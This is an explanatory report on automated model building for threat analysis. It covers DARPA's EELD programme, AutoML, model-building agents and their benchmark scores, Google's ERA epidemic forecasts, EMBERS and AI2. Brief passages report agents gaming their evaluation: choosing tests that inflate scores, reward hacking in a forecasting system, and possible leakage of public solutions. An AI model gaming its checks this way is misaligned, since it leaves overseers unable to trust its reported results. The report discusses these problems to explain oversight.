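# Threat-analysis systems that build and test their own models, and how people can oversee them

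## What does it mean for a threat-analysis system to build its own models?

Threat analysis means using data to judge which people, events or activity are likely to cause harm. Company security teams do it when they search network records for signs of a break-in, border agencies when they decide which travellers to question, and health agencies when they watch for the start of an epidemic. Much of this work now relies on predictive models, which are rules learned from past cases. A model gives each new case a score, such as how likely a login is to be an attack, or a class, such as "attack" or "harmless".

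Analysts and engineers have usually built predictive models themselves, choosing the data and the learning method, checking the result and putting it to use. In automated model building, software does some or all of this work, so a system generates, tests, deploys or changes its own models. Some security products already update their models this way, and the idea is more than two decades old.

### An example: suspicious logins

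Suppose a company wants to catch attackers who log in with stolen passwords. It has records of 10,000 past logins, each with the time, country, device and number of failed attempts beforehand. Investigators have given each login a label, either "attack" or "harmless". Of the 10,000 logins, 100 were attacks.

The company gives 8,000 of the labelled logins to a learning program as training data. The program searches for combinations that separate the attacks from the rest, perhaps a new device together with an unfamiliar country and several failed passwords. It produces a model that scores each login from 0 to 1, and the company picks a cutoff above which the model raises an alarm. The remaining 2,000 logins, 20 of them attacks, are held-out data, used only to test the model. Without them, the company could not tell whether the model had found a real pattern or memorised its training cases.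 The test also misleads if the data contain information that would be missing in real use, a fault called leakage.

Suppose the model flags 30 of the 2,000 held-out logins, and 15 of those are attacks. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real threats that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 99%, because 15 false alarms and five missed attacks make 20 errors in 2,000 cases. But a model that never flags anything also makes 20 errors, so accuracy is close to useless when the base rate (how common real threats are among all the cases) is this low. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the attacks but also cause more false alarms, and somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra attack caught.

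A model can get worse even if nobody changes it. If the company opens an office in Singapore, logins from there in the middle of the night become ordinary. If attackers start routing their connections through the victim's home town, an unfamiliar country is no longer much of a clue. Such a change over time in the data, or in what the data imply, is called drift, and it is the main practical reason for wanting a model that updates itself.

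Threat analysis often uses mixed data, which combines several kinds, such as text, images, tables, logs and networks of contacts. A person or a system therefore has to make many more choices before any learning starts than with a single table of logins.

### Four steps, three degrees of human involvement

The login model goes through four steps: generation, testing, deployment and changes after deployment. At each step, a person can do the work, a machine can do it up to an approval point and then wait until a person agrees, or a machine can do it alone.

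| Step | A person does it | A machine does it, with an approval point | A machine does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | An analyst chooses the inputs and the learning method | Software builds candidate models; an analyst picks one | Software builds candidates and picks one itself |
| Testing | An analyst sets aside held-out data and measures precision and recall | Software runs the tests; an analyst accepts or rejects the results | Software chooses the test and passes or fails the model |
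| Deploying | An engineer installs the model | Software prepares the model; it goes live after sign-off | A model that passes goes live at once |
| Changing | An analyst notices drift and rebuilds the model | Software detects drift and retrains; the new version waits for sign-off | Software retrains and replaces the old version |

"Without human intervention" can therefore mean different things. A supplier might use the phrase for a model that retrains every night on inputs an engineer chose years ago. A researcher might use it for a program that invents its own models but never deploys one. Three possibilities at each of four steps give 81 arrangements, and a reader can't tell from the phrase alone which one is meant.

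A security team may review every login that the model flags and still have no say in how the model changes. The team would see the false alarms but not the attacks that last night's new version stopped flagging. Even in the right-hand column, people still decided what counts as an attack, supplied the first labels and set the pass mark.

Three different kinds of system are called "autonomous". The first is a fixed model that runs automatically. It may lock accounts when nobody is watching, but it does not build models, and it remains the same model that somebody tested.

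Retraining on new data changes a model, but its inputs, learning method and test stay as people set them. The people who approved this setup have not seen the versions it later produces. The old model may also influence the new data. For example, if investigators check only the logins that the model flags, the next version learns from labels that the previous version helped to select, which creates a feedback loop.

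A system that chooses its own inputs, method and test has no fixed recipe for building a model. It might drop country of origin as an input, add typing speed, switch to another learning method and pick the weeks on which to test the result. AutoML (software that searches for the best-scoring combination of learning methods and settings) does part of this. A model-building agent (a language model with tools that writes, runs and revises the code of a predictive model) can attempt all of it. A reviewer checks a fixed model by examining the model itself, and a retraining model by examining its recipe and stream of data. When a system builds its own models, the reviewer also has to examine how it searches for them, including how it tests them.

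### Systems that trained themselves, around 2000

The cost of labelling data was an early problem in intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that watches for break-ins. A model trained on one network tended to do poorly on another, and few organisations could pay experts to label new records for each network. Around 2000, Eleazar Eskin, Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues at Columbia University designed an architecture called Adaptive Model Generation, which automated data collection, training and deployment. Sensors on the monitored machines sent records to a central database. A model generator trained on these records and distributed the resulting models to detectors, which applied them to new activity.

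The group also worked on methods that learn from unlabeled records, which might already contain some attacks. These methods assumed that attacks are rare and look different from ordinary activity. When that is true, a program can learn what is normal and flag the rest. It will miss an attacker who behaves like everyone else.

### Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery

Ted Senator managed the Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a 2002 talk, *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*, he contrasted terrorist plots with the outliers that ordinary fraud detection looks for. Getting a pilot's licence, paying cash for an air ticket or overstaying a visa is not in itself a sign of terrorism, and a competent plotter will make each step look normal. Senator called such behaviour "in-liers". Only the combination is suspicious,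 so the software had to learn patterns in a network of people, organisations, places and events rather than a profile of one account.

EELD grew out of a planning meeting in June 1998 and started in the summer of 2001, a few months before the September 11 attacks, according to *Relational Data Mining with Inductive Logic Programming for Link Discovery* (Mooney, Melville and colleagues, 2004). It had three technical parts: evidence extraction would pull facts about relationships out of written reports, link discovery would connect those facts and match them against suspicious patterns, and pattern learning would find the patterns. In its call for proposals, *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) Program* (2001), DARPA wanted systems that could learn models of threatening scenarios "from a small number of example instances". It rated pattern learning the least mature of the three parts.

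DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) divides the work between analyst and machine. Experienced intelligence analysts would supply the first patterns. The software would then refine these patterns to better separate suspicious from legitimate activity, suggest patterns that nobody had thought of, and adapt known ones as adversaries and ordinary people changed their behaviour. In the table's terms, DARPA wanted to automate much of generating and changing. Analysts would still decide whether a particular match had an innocent explanation. EFF's *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD)*, a copy of the programme's web page, lists patterns with a single type of link as the goal for 2002, and patterns with several types of entity and link for 2003. DARPA expected a finished pattern-learning module in early 2005.

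These aims conflicted. A bank can wait for a few cases of a new fraud and then update its system, but Senator considered such a delay unacceptable for rare events on the scale of September 11. A program still needs examples to learn from, so the researchers used other crimes and simulated plots as stand-ins.

Mooney's group at the University of Texas, with partners at Wisconsin, used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for if-then rules that cover the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. One task was to decide which events in a database of Russian nuclear smuggling belonged together. One rule the program learned links two events if a person involved in the first played the same role in a third event, and that third event involved material from the second. This rule covered 43 of the 140 linked pairs and none of the unlinked ones. On held-out cases,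 the learned rules were right 85% of the time, and almost 90% when the researchers combined 25 sets of rules, compared with 78% for always guessing "not linked".

A second task, recognising whether a contract killing was aimed at a rival, went less well. Mooney and colleagues had only 72 killings to learn from, and reached 59% accuracy with one set of rules and 69% with a combination, against 52% for always guessing the more common answer. On simulated murders the best program reached 97%, where calling every murder "not for hire" would have scored 79%. The tasks differ, so the real and simulated results are not directly comparable. Still, a simulator follows written rules, which makes its cases easier for a program that looks for rules.

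Congress intervened while this work was under way. EELD had become part of DARPA's Information Awareness Office, whose plans to search personal records had caused a public outcry over privacy. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) ordered that the office "be terminated immediately" and listed the few projects that DARPA could keep, which did not include EELD. The same law made an exception for counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence, but they could be deployed only in lawful military operations abroad and in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, that some of EELD's 18 data-mining projects survived under this exception.

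Holder and Cook (2006), in *Graph-Based Structural Pattern Learning*, describe pattern-learning work done under an Air Force programme called EAGLE. Their program, SUBDUE, represents people and events as a network and searches for a small part of it that recurs in the threat examples but not in the harmless ones. They also built a version that updated its patterns as new data arrived. It found the same best patterns as a full rerun, in about five minutes instead of nearly four hours.

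The quality of the patterns is harder to judge. On simulated events, SUBDUE's accuracy rose from 63% in 2003 to 80% in 2004. The later data averaged 28 threat events to 280 harmless ones, so calling every event harmless would have been right about 91% of the time. Holder and Cook do not explain how they computed accuracy, so 80% may be better than it looks, but we can't tell without precision and recall.

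EAGLE had a contractor, Information Extraction & Transport, handle testing separately from the learning programs. The contractor generated simulated populations with threats hidden in them, kept the answer key, and scored what the detection software found. *Expressive Threat Detection Validation Framework* (Schrag and Goldfedder, 2006) describes the planned settings, which went from roughly one threat event for every 12 background events in the first year to one for every 12,500 in the fourth, in a population of about a million simulated people.

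Software that picks its own inputs can pick misleading ones when its data come from a network. Standard learning methods assume that cases are independent, which is not true of cases in a network. Suppose investigators have recorded more phone calls for suspects than for other people. The total length of a person's recorded calls will then seem to predict guilt, simply because suspects have more calls to add up. *Transformative Pattern Learning* (Jensen, 2006) reports that such differences in the number of links lead learning programs to misleading correlations. David Jensen's group at the University of Massachusetts corrected for this with randomisation tests, and got smaller models that predicted as well or better.

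Those models could estimate a property of something already in the data, such as whether a payment was legitimate. They could not infer that an unrecorded link existed or that three people formed a cell, which is much of what a counterterrorism analyst would want to know. Jensen described models that handled both structure and properties as "still more dream than reality".

Congress closed the office over privacy concerns, so the closure is not evidence for or against the method. The accuracy figures come from news reports and simulations, and even there good scores were sometimes hard to tell from bad ones. EELD did not settle whether such a system can work or how anyone could tell when it doesn't, and any system of this kind raises both questions.

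## How does a machine generate a predictive model from mixed data?

EELD's learning programs searched for if-then rules whose form their designers had fixed. Model-building software still tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well, but it now has far more to choose from. AutoML chooses from a preset list of learning methods and settings. A model-building agent writes the learning program, so it can change parts of the work that no preset list covers.

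### AutoML: searching a menu

The company in the login example, with its 8,000 training logins, could use logistic regression, which gives each clue a weight and adds the weights up, or boosted trees, which add up the answers from many short lists of yes-or-no questions. Each method has settings, such as how many questions deep a tree can go. A good method with bad settings can perform worse than a weaker method with good settings, so AutoML chooses the method and its settings together.

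To compare candidates, the program divides the training data into $K$ equal parts. It trains a candidate on all parts but one, measures the errors on the part it left out (the validation data), and repeats this until it has left out each part once. It looks for the method and settings with the lowest average loss:

$$(A^*,\lambda^*)=\underset{A\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda_A}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}L\left(A_\lambda,\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

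Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available methods, $A$ is one of them, and $\Lambda_A$ is the set of settings that $A$ allows. $A_\lambda$ is $A$ with the settings $\lambda$. In round $i$, $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ is the training data and $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ is the validation data, which is left out of training. $L$ is the loss, a penalty for the errors that $A_\lambda$ makes on the validation data after training. "Arg min" means the method and settings with the smallest average loss, and the stars mark them.

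Suppose $K$ is 4, so each part holds 2,000 logins, 20 of them attacks. The company counts 10 points for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, which gives a model that never flags anything a loss of 200. One round of search might go like this:

| Candidate | Loss on each of the four parts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96, 104, 110, 90 | 100 |
| Boosted trees, 3 questions deep | 72, 84, 78, 66 | 75 |
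| Boosted trees, 10 questions deep | 62, 118, 102, 78 | 90 |

The shallow trees do better overall. The deep trees do very well on one part and badly on another, probably because they have memorised oddities of their training logins. A simple search would now try more settings at random, but a better one fits a rough curve to the results so far and tries settings where the curve is low or where there are few results, perhaps trees four or five questions deep. The search continues until time runs out. The lowest of several hundred losses is partly luck, so the company still needs its 2,000 held-out logins to test the chosen model.

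Many AutoML programs then combine several models. They start with the best one and add whichever other model most lowers the validation loss when they average the scores, then look for another. Averaging helps because different models make different mistakes. If $n$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of each pair have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

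$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If ten models have unrelated errors, the variance of their average is 10% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55%, and adding more models hardly helps. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) applies this argument to epidemic forecasting and recommends building models whose errors are independent, even though forecasters usually judge each model by its accuracy alone.

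AutoML can only choose from a fixed list of options. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that human experts have to define those options, and that AutoML programs cannot readily introduce a new algorithm or change a whole training system. Some AutoML tools also clean data and construct inputs, but they pick those steps from a list too. If the company's table has no column for the distance between a user's last two logins, and nothing on the list would compute it, the search will never reveal that impossible journeys are a good sign of a stolen password.

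### Agents that write the code

A model-building agent starts with the data, a description of the task and a way of scoring the result. Its language model drafts a complete program that loads and cleans the data, trains a predictive model and writes out predictions. The agent runs this program in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and repairs the code. If it runs, the agent reads the score, changes the program and tries again. After hours of this, it submits the version that scored best on its validation data.

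The agent also has to decide which version to revise next. If it always revises the best one, it may spend all its time refining a poor idea. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps all versions in a branching graph. A version gets a reward of −1 if it fails to run, 1 if it runs without improving on its branch, and 2 if it sets a new best score for the branch. The search favours branches with a high average reward and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. As time runs out, it more often revises the best versions from any branch. When a branch stalls, the language model gets a record of that branch's recent attempts, or good programs from other branches to borrow from. When the whole search stalls, the system merges ideas from several branches into a new one.

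*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAXIST, which runs a population of agents in parallel. Before writing any code, each agent must write down what it will change and what result would count as support. An outside program scores the results, and the next generation of agents inherits the findings. Chen and colleagues' agent lists what might be limiting the score and tests one change at a time, undoing any that improves the score less than it predicted. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, saves the whole working folder at each milestone, including the trained models, so that the agent can return to that point.

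It is not clear how much these designs matter. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares a simple set-up called Malena with more elaborate ones on 30 machine-learning tasks. Malena matched or beat them with every language model except a small one, Gemma 4 31B, with which MLEvolve scored higher, though within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 10 hours. These results suggest that much of an agent's ability comes from the language model, and that a strong model needs less help organising its search.

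An agent that can write code can choose how to process its data and test its model. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, with 2,029 comments to learn from. The agent's program turned each comment and rule into numbers, measured how similar they were, and counted the web links in the comment. Because the final test would include rules that were absent from the training data, the agent held out all the comments about one rule at a time and tested the model on them. A random split would have put comments about the same rule in both the training and test sets, making the test easier than the real task.

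An AutoML program that receives a finished table would not normally invent those inputs or notice that the split was wrong. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage in genomics. The system's programs beat published methods even after an automated tuner had optimised those methods' settings. The best program combined two existing methods, using one to correct the data before applying the other.

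But an agent that can choose a better test can also choose one that inflates its score, and some agents do exploit the way they are scored. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a tool for discarding versions whose good scores it suspects come from leakage, though the agent has to notice the problem before it can use the tool.

### Putting different kinds of data together

Suppose a customs agency wants to find people who send weapon parts by post. For each sender, it has officers' written reports, a table of payments, and X-ray images of parcels. Learning methods work on numbers, so software first turns each source into a list of numbers called a representation. A language model can do this for the reports and an image model for the X-rays, while the list for the payments consists of totals and counts.

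Early merging joins these lists end to end and trains one model on the result. Late merging trains a separate model on each source and then combines their scores:

$$\text{early: } f\bigl([r_{\text{text}},\,r_{\text{pay}},\,r_{\text{image}}]\bigr)\qquad\text{late: } w_1p_{\text{text}}+w_2p_{\text{pay}}+w_3p_{\text{image}}$$

The $r$'s are the representations, $f$ is the single model, the $p$'s are the three separate scores, and the $w$'s are weights that add up to 1. If a sender scores 0.7 on text, 0.4 on payments and 0.9 on images, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, late merging gives 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.71.

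A parcel's paperwork might describe toys while its X-ray shows a thick steel tube. Both items are common in parcels, so the text model and the image model each give it a low score. Late merging adds up the low scores and lets the parcel through. With early merging, one model receives both lists at once and can learn that the combination is odd. The parcel is an example of Senator's "in-liers", cases where each fact looks normal by itself. But a model with thousands of inputs needs many examples, and an agency may have caught only a few dozen smugglers. Systems can also mix the two approaches, for instance by merging text and images early and adding a separate payment score at the end.

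**Missing sources.** If the sender in the first example has no X-ray, late merging can drop that term and rescale the other weights, which gives (0.14 + 0.12) / 0.5 = 0.52. The score falls from 0.71 even though nobody has learned anything reassuring about the sender. Early merging has to fill the gap, usually with a typical value and a marker for "no image". If officers X-ray only the parcels they already suspect, the marker also indicates whom they suspected. The model may then score well in testing by reproducing their suspicions, but be of little use on parcels that no officer has looked at.

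Every record needs two times, one for when the event happened and one for when the agency learned of it. Suppose an officer inspects a parcel on 3 March and files the report on 10 March, but the agency wants a score on 4 March, when the parcel leaves the depot. If the software joins records by the date of the event, the training data will include a report that did not exist when the score was needed. This error is called leakage. Time zones can also put events in the wrong order. If a bank uses universal time and the depot uses local time, a payment made after a delivery can seem to come before it.

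Matching software can merge two people's records or split one person's record in two. If two senders share a name and a year of birth, the software may treat them as one person and put a smuggler's payments on an innocent woman's record. The merged record also has unusually many links, and Jensen's group found that differences in the number of links mislead learning programs. If the software instead lists one smuggler under two spellings, he can appear in both the training data and the held-out data, and the model's score then includes recognising someone it was trained on. The held-out data usually come from the same matching software and contain the same mistakes, so the score doesn't reveal them. An agent can write code to look for suspicious matches, but somebody has to check a sample of them against evidence of the people's identities.

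Recent tests of agents on mixed data have mostly avoided this last problem. Google Research (2026) used its system to estimate carbon dioxide from a weather satellite that scans a whole hemisphere every 10 minutes. The model combined 16 bands of light with weather data, the angle of the sun and the day of the year. The precise measurements needed for training came from satellites that cover only a tiny part of the Earth's surface, one of which returns to each place only every 16 days. The researchers checked the results against other years and a network of ground stations. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that the same system combined economic indicators, Google search trends and consumer sentiment to forecast US retail sales. Its forecasts matched or beat a commercial consensus estimate and a forecast from the Chicago Fed. Both tasks involve awkward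 timing, but neither requires working out whether two records belong to the same person.

*EpiGuard* (2026), which is closer to threat analysis, describes an agent that gives early warning of epidemics. A language model assesses evidence, and the system chooses forecasting models from a pool. In one case study, the system used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four, and detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice. One real outbreak doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms, which a health agency would need to know before relying on it.

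### How good are the agents?

OpenAI released MLE-bench, the most widely used test of model-building agents, in 2024. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The tasks include text, images and tables. An agent gets the description and the training data, and a separate program marks its predictions against hidden answers and compares the score with those of the human entrants. The main result is usually the share of tasks on which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which requires finishing in the top 10% in the largest competitions and the top 40% in the smallest.

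The best agent in the original *MLE-bench* paper won medals on 16.9% of tasks. By January 2026, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, had reached 56.4%. MLEvolve, in June, and Iris, which *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) presented in August, came to about 65% in half the usual time. Later systems did better still:

| System | Source | Time per task | Tasks with a medal |
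|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with AIDE | *MLE-bench* | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Zhu and colleagues | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve | Du and colleagues | 12 hours | 65.3% |
| Iris | *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* | 12 hours | 64.9% |
| ScienceFlow | *ScienceFlow* | 24 hours | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent | Chen and colleagues | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Chen and colleagues | 48 hours | 76.0% |

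PRAXIST has the highest result on the full set, with medals on 60 of the 75 tasks (80.0%). Li and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent with no special components for building predictive models, using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code won 55 medals (73.3%). Model fees for the full set were about $3,000 for PRAXIST and about $38,000 for Claude Code.

Small gaps between these systems' scores mean little because the systems use different language models and time limits, and a single task is worth 1.3 percentage points. ScienceFlow's score has a margin of 1.2 points, so Pro² Agent's 24-hour result, which is only half a point higher, doesn't show that Pro² Agent is better. The rise from 16.9% to 80% is far too large for such differences to explain.

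Many papers report results only on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 easier tasks. MLExpert won medals on 72.7% of those, more than Iris's 64.9% on the full set but less than Iris's 80.3% on the easy tasks. Iris won medals on only 44.4% of the hard tasks, so we can infer little about performance on the full set from a score on the subset.

Leakage is a more serious worry, because the winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions are public and an agent that can search the web may find them. Jin and colleagues report that the official leaderboard has stopped taking new entries, partly because of fairness concerns. They built their own benchmark, in which the agent could learn only from competitions that the test competition could not have influenced. Notes from those competitions still improved the agent's scores on all 12 test tasks, so experience from related problems helps even when the agent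 has no access to the answers.

MLE-bench also leaves out much of what makes the customs example hard. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks have clear problems, clean datasets and simple measures of success. On such tasks, agents now perform at the level of good human competitors. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR similarly found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

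### Google's epidemic forecasts

An agent's forecasts have also been tested on outcomes that nobody knew in advance. Aygün and colleagues' system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), wrote programs to forecast how many people with COVID-19 US hospitals would admit. These forecasts were compared with the ensemble of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. The hub combines weekly forecasts from dozens of expert teams. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) explains that an earlier version of the hub took the median of the forecasts, weighting each team equally. The combined forecast performed steadily over time compared with the other models, though it was not always the most accurate for a given date.

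ERA gives the language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and stores every program it writes in a tree. To decide which program $u$ to revise next, it looks for the highest value of

$$\text{rank}(u)+c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}.$$

The first term is higher for programs that score better than the others. $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, and $V(u)$ counts $u$ and all its descendants. $N$ is the sum of these counts across the tree, and $c$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the search favors programs with fewer descendants. With 100 programs and an $N$ of 400, a new program gets a bonus of 0.1, while one with 48 descendants gets only 0.004. The search therefore selects good programs more often until they have been revised many times, then moves on to others.

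Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs. On a related flu task, Aygün and colleagues compared the tree search with taking the best of many independent attempts. The tree search did better with all five language models they tested, by less than 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A forecast covered 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three, and had to give a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. The hub's score penalises a range for being wide and, more heavily, for missing the true number. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance that a state will have between 100 and 140 admissions. If the true number falls inside that range, the penalty is the range's width, 40. If the true number is 150, the penalty rises by 10 points for each of the 10 admissions outside the range, to 140. The weighted interval score averages such penalties over ranges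 of different widths, together with the error of the best guess, so a lower score is better.

For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model by its score on the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average score of 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 of the hub's ensemble (lower is better). The researchers also had ERA rebuild eight of the competing models from short public descriptions and then combine them in pairs. Many of the best hybrids joined different kinds of model, such as a model of how infection spreads and a statistical model of recent trends. Fourteen of ERA's models beat the ensemble, although that comparison covered only three weeks in April 2025.

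The researchers did all of this retrospectively, running ERA on data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the expert teams had forecast during the season with whatever hospitals had reported at the time. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, especially around holidays. Aygün and colleagues said they had ignored this difference. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that the difference explained nearly all of the improvement.

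They sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure had changed after the forecast date. Where it had changed by 1% or less, ERA and the ensemble did equally well. Where it had changed by more than 25%, ERA's score was 31% better. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage, and in those cases bad early figures had clearly distorted the ensemble's forecasts. The customs agency had the same problem with the late report, but this was on a national scale. ERA's validation could not have detected the problem, because the six weeks it used for choosing models also contained corrected figures.

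Google then entered the live competition, submitting weekly forecasts for flu from November 2025 and later for COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. A mid-February file from the CDC (2026) charts Google's flu forecasts alongside those of universities and Los Alamos. In this test, ERA could use only the information the other teams had. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of ERA's models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for all three viruses. Dorfman and Brenner rank Google first for each virus in average accuracy over the season. Bracher and Funk accept the live result and see no conflict with their criticism, since Google had changed the system substantially and now combined several models instead of choosing one. The earlier test made ERA look better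 than it was, but a later version could compete with the best human teams.

### The question, the data and the score

People still set up the problem in each case. Kaggle's organisers chose what to predict, collected the answers and decided how to score the entries. For the COVID-19 forecasts, the hub had chosen hospital admissions as the target and the weighted interval score as the measure of accuracy. Google's researchers picked the data and replaced missing values with zeros so that ERA's programs would run. They also supplied ideas, including the descriptions of the rival models.

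A machine can do some of this preparation. To train MLExpert, Du and colleagues built a group of agents that turn old Kaggle competitions into new exercises, each with hidden answers and a scoring program. People then reviewed the exercises and threw out those with faulty labels or scoring. But every exercise began with a competition in which somebody had already asked a clear question and recorded the answers.

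The choice of score can change what the machine builds. The hub's penalties grow with the number of admissions, so a model can do well overall by concentrating on large states. A logarithmic scale penalizes a twofold error about equally in Wyoming and California. Martinson and colleagues found that this scale also prevented reward hacking in their forecasting system. The customs agency would have to make a harder choice, which no dataset can settle, about how many innocent people's parcels it is willing to open for each smuggler it catches.

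The agency would also have worse data to learn from. Hospitals report their admissions within weeks, so forecasters soon find out which predictions were right. But a smuggler who is never caught stays in the agency's records as harmless, and the next model is trained on that label.

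## Which threat-analysis systems already update themselves, and how well do they work?

Threat-analysis systems in daily use get their labels in different ways. One checked its forecasts against newspapers, while others learn from analysts' verdicts on earlier alarms or from artificial attacks that a language model generates.

Five systems have enough published detail to show which steps are automated and where people are still involved. Their developers wrote all the main accounts and ran most of the tests. Only EMBERS was tested by an outside team, which scored its forecasts.

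### EMBERS: protests in Latin America

EMBERS forecasts civil unrest, such as protests and strikes, from public data. It began running in 2012 with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes how it ran around the clock in ten Latin American countries, using news, blogs, tweets, food prices and exchange rates. Each forecast gives a date, a city, the group expected to protest and their reason. One alert from February 2014 predicted that people working in business would protest violently over economic policy in Caracas on the 18th.

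People designed the five models behind these forecasts. One looked for announcements of protests and converted phrases like "next Saturday" into calendar dates. Another combined prices, exchange rates and news, and a simple baseline assumed that protests would continue at their past rate. A keyword model was the part that changed by itself. It started with a short list of words about unrest and used Twitter to learn others specific to a country and time. In Venezuela in 2014, it added the term "toilet paper" because shortages had become a new cause of protest. A final program removed duplicates and decided which alerts to send, and analysts could set it to send more or fewer.

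MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly catalogue of protests from the main newspapers in each country, and EMBERS had to submit its forecasts beforehand. A forecast earned up to one point each for the date, the place, the group and the type of protest. The scoring matched each forecast with at most one event, and counted unmatched forecasts as false alarms and unmatched events as misses.

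| Measure | IARPA's target for month 36 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 3.5 | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Average lead time | 7 days | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days |
| Score for stated probabilities | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

By month 36, EMBERS had beaten three of the five targets and narrowly missed the other two. Between months 12 and 24, precision rose sharply while recall fell, which is consistent with the system sending fewer alerts and limiting them to those more likely to be correct.

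The lead time runs from the forecast to the newspaper report, so a forecast could count even if the protest had already begun, as long as no newspaper had reported it yet. Many of the events were also easy to predict. In Argentina, mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorship protest in the same square on the same weekday, and unions announce big marches in advance.

EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's June 2013 protests, which began after the government raised transport fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew to involve millions of people. It forecast the steep rise that followed and the spread to other cities, and 68% of its alerts came from the model that looks for announcements. Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on months with far more protests of some kind than usual, and it caught more of these events than the baseline did. But June 2013 is one of those months, so a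 system can do well on this test and still miss the day a crisis begins.

Two years later, in early 2015, the team replaced the program that finds dates in text. The new one did not support Portuguese, so the team translated its Spanish rules, but these weren't enough. The announcement model then missed many dates, so EMBERS failed to forecast the sudden growth of that March's protests, which drew about a million Brazilians. The team found the cause afterwards. People in charge of changes can still make bad ones, and if they don't test the part they changed, they may learn of the damage only when forecasts fail.

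Compiling the catalogue of real protests took more human work than anything else in the project. The catalogue included only protests that newspapers reported, which limits what the scores can measure. Missing an unreported protest did not lower EMBERS's score, and predicting one counted as a false alarm.

### AI2: an analyst's answers, every day

A security system has to get its labels from someone who investigates, because newspapers do not report most fraud and break-ins. *AI2*, a 2016 paper by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues at MIT and the security company PatternEx, describes such a system. The system watches a website for fraud and stolen accounts. Each day it computes 24 numbers for every user, such as how much they spent and how many places they logged in from, and looks for unusual users.

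One of its three methods for this is a neural network that compresses a user's numbers and then tries to rebuild them. If $x_{ij}$ is number $j$ for user $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rebuilt value, the user's score is the total squared error:

$$e_i=\sum_j (x_{ij}-r_{ij})^2$$

If people who buy more items nearly always spend more money, the network can store one number instead of two and rebuild both fairly well. A user who buys 40 items but spends nothing does not fit this pattern, so the error is large and the score is high. AI2 converts the scores from all three methods to probabilities and averages them.

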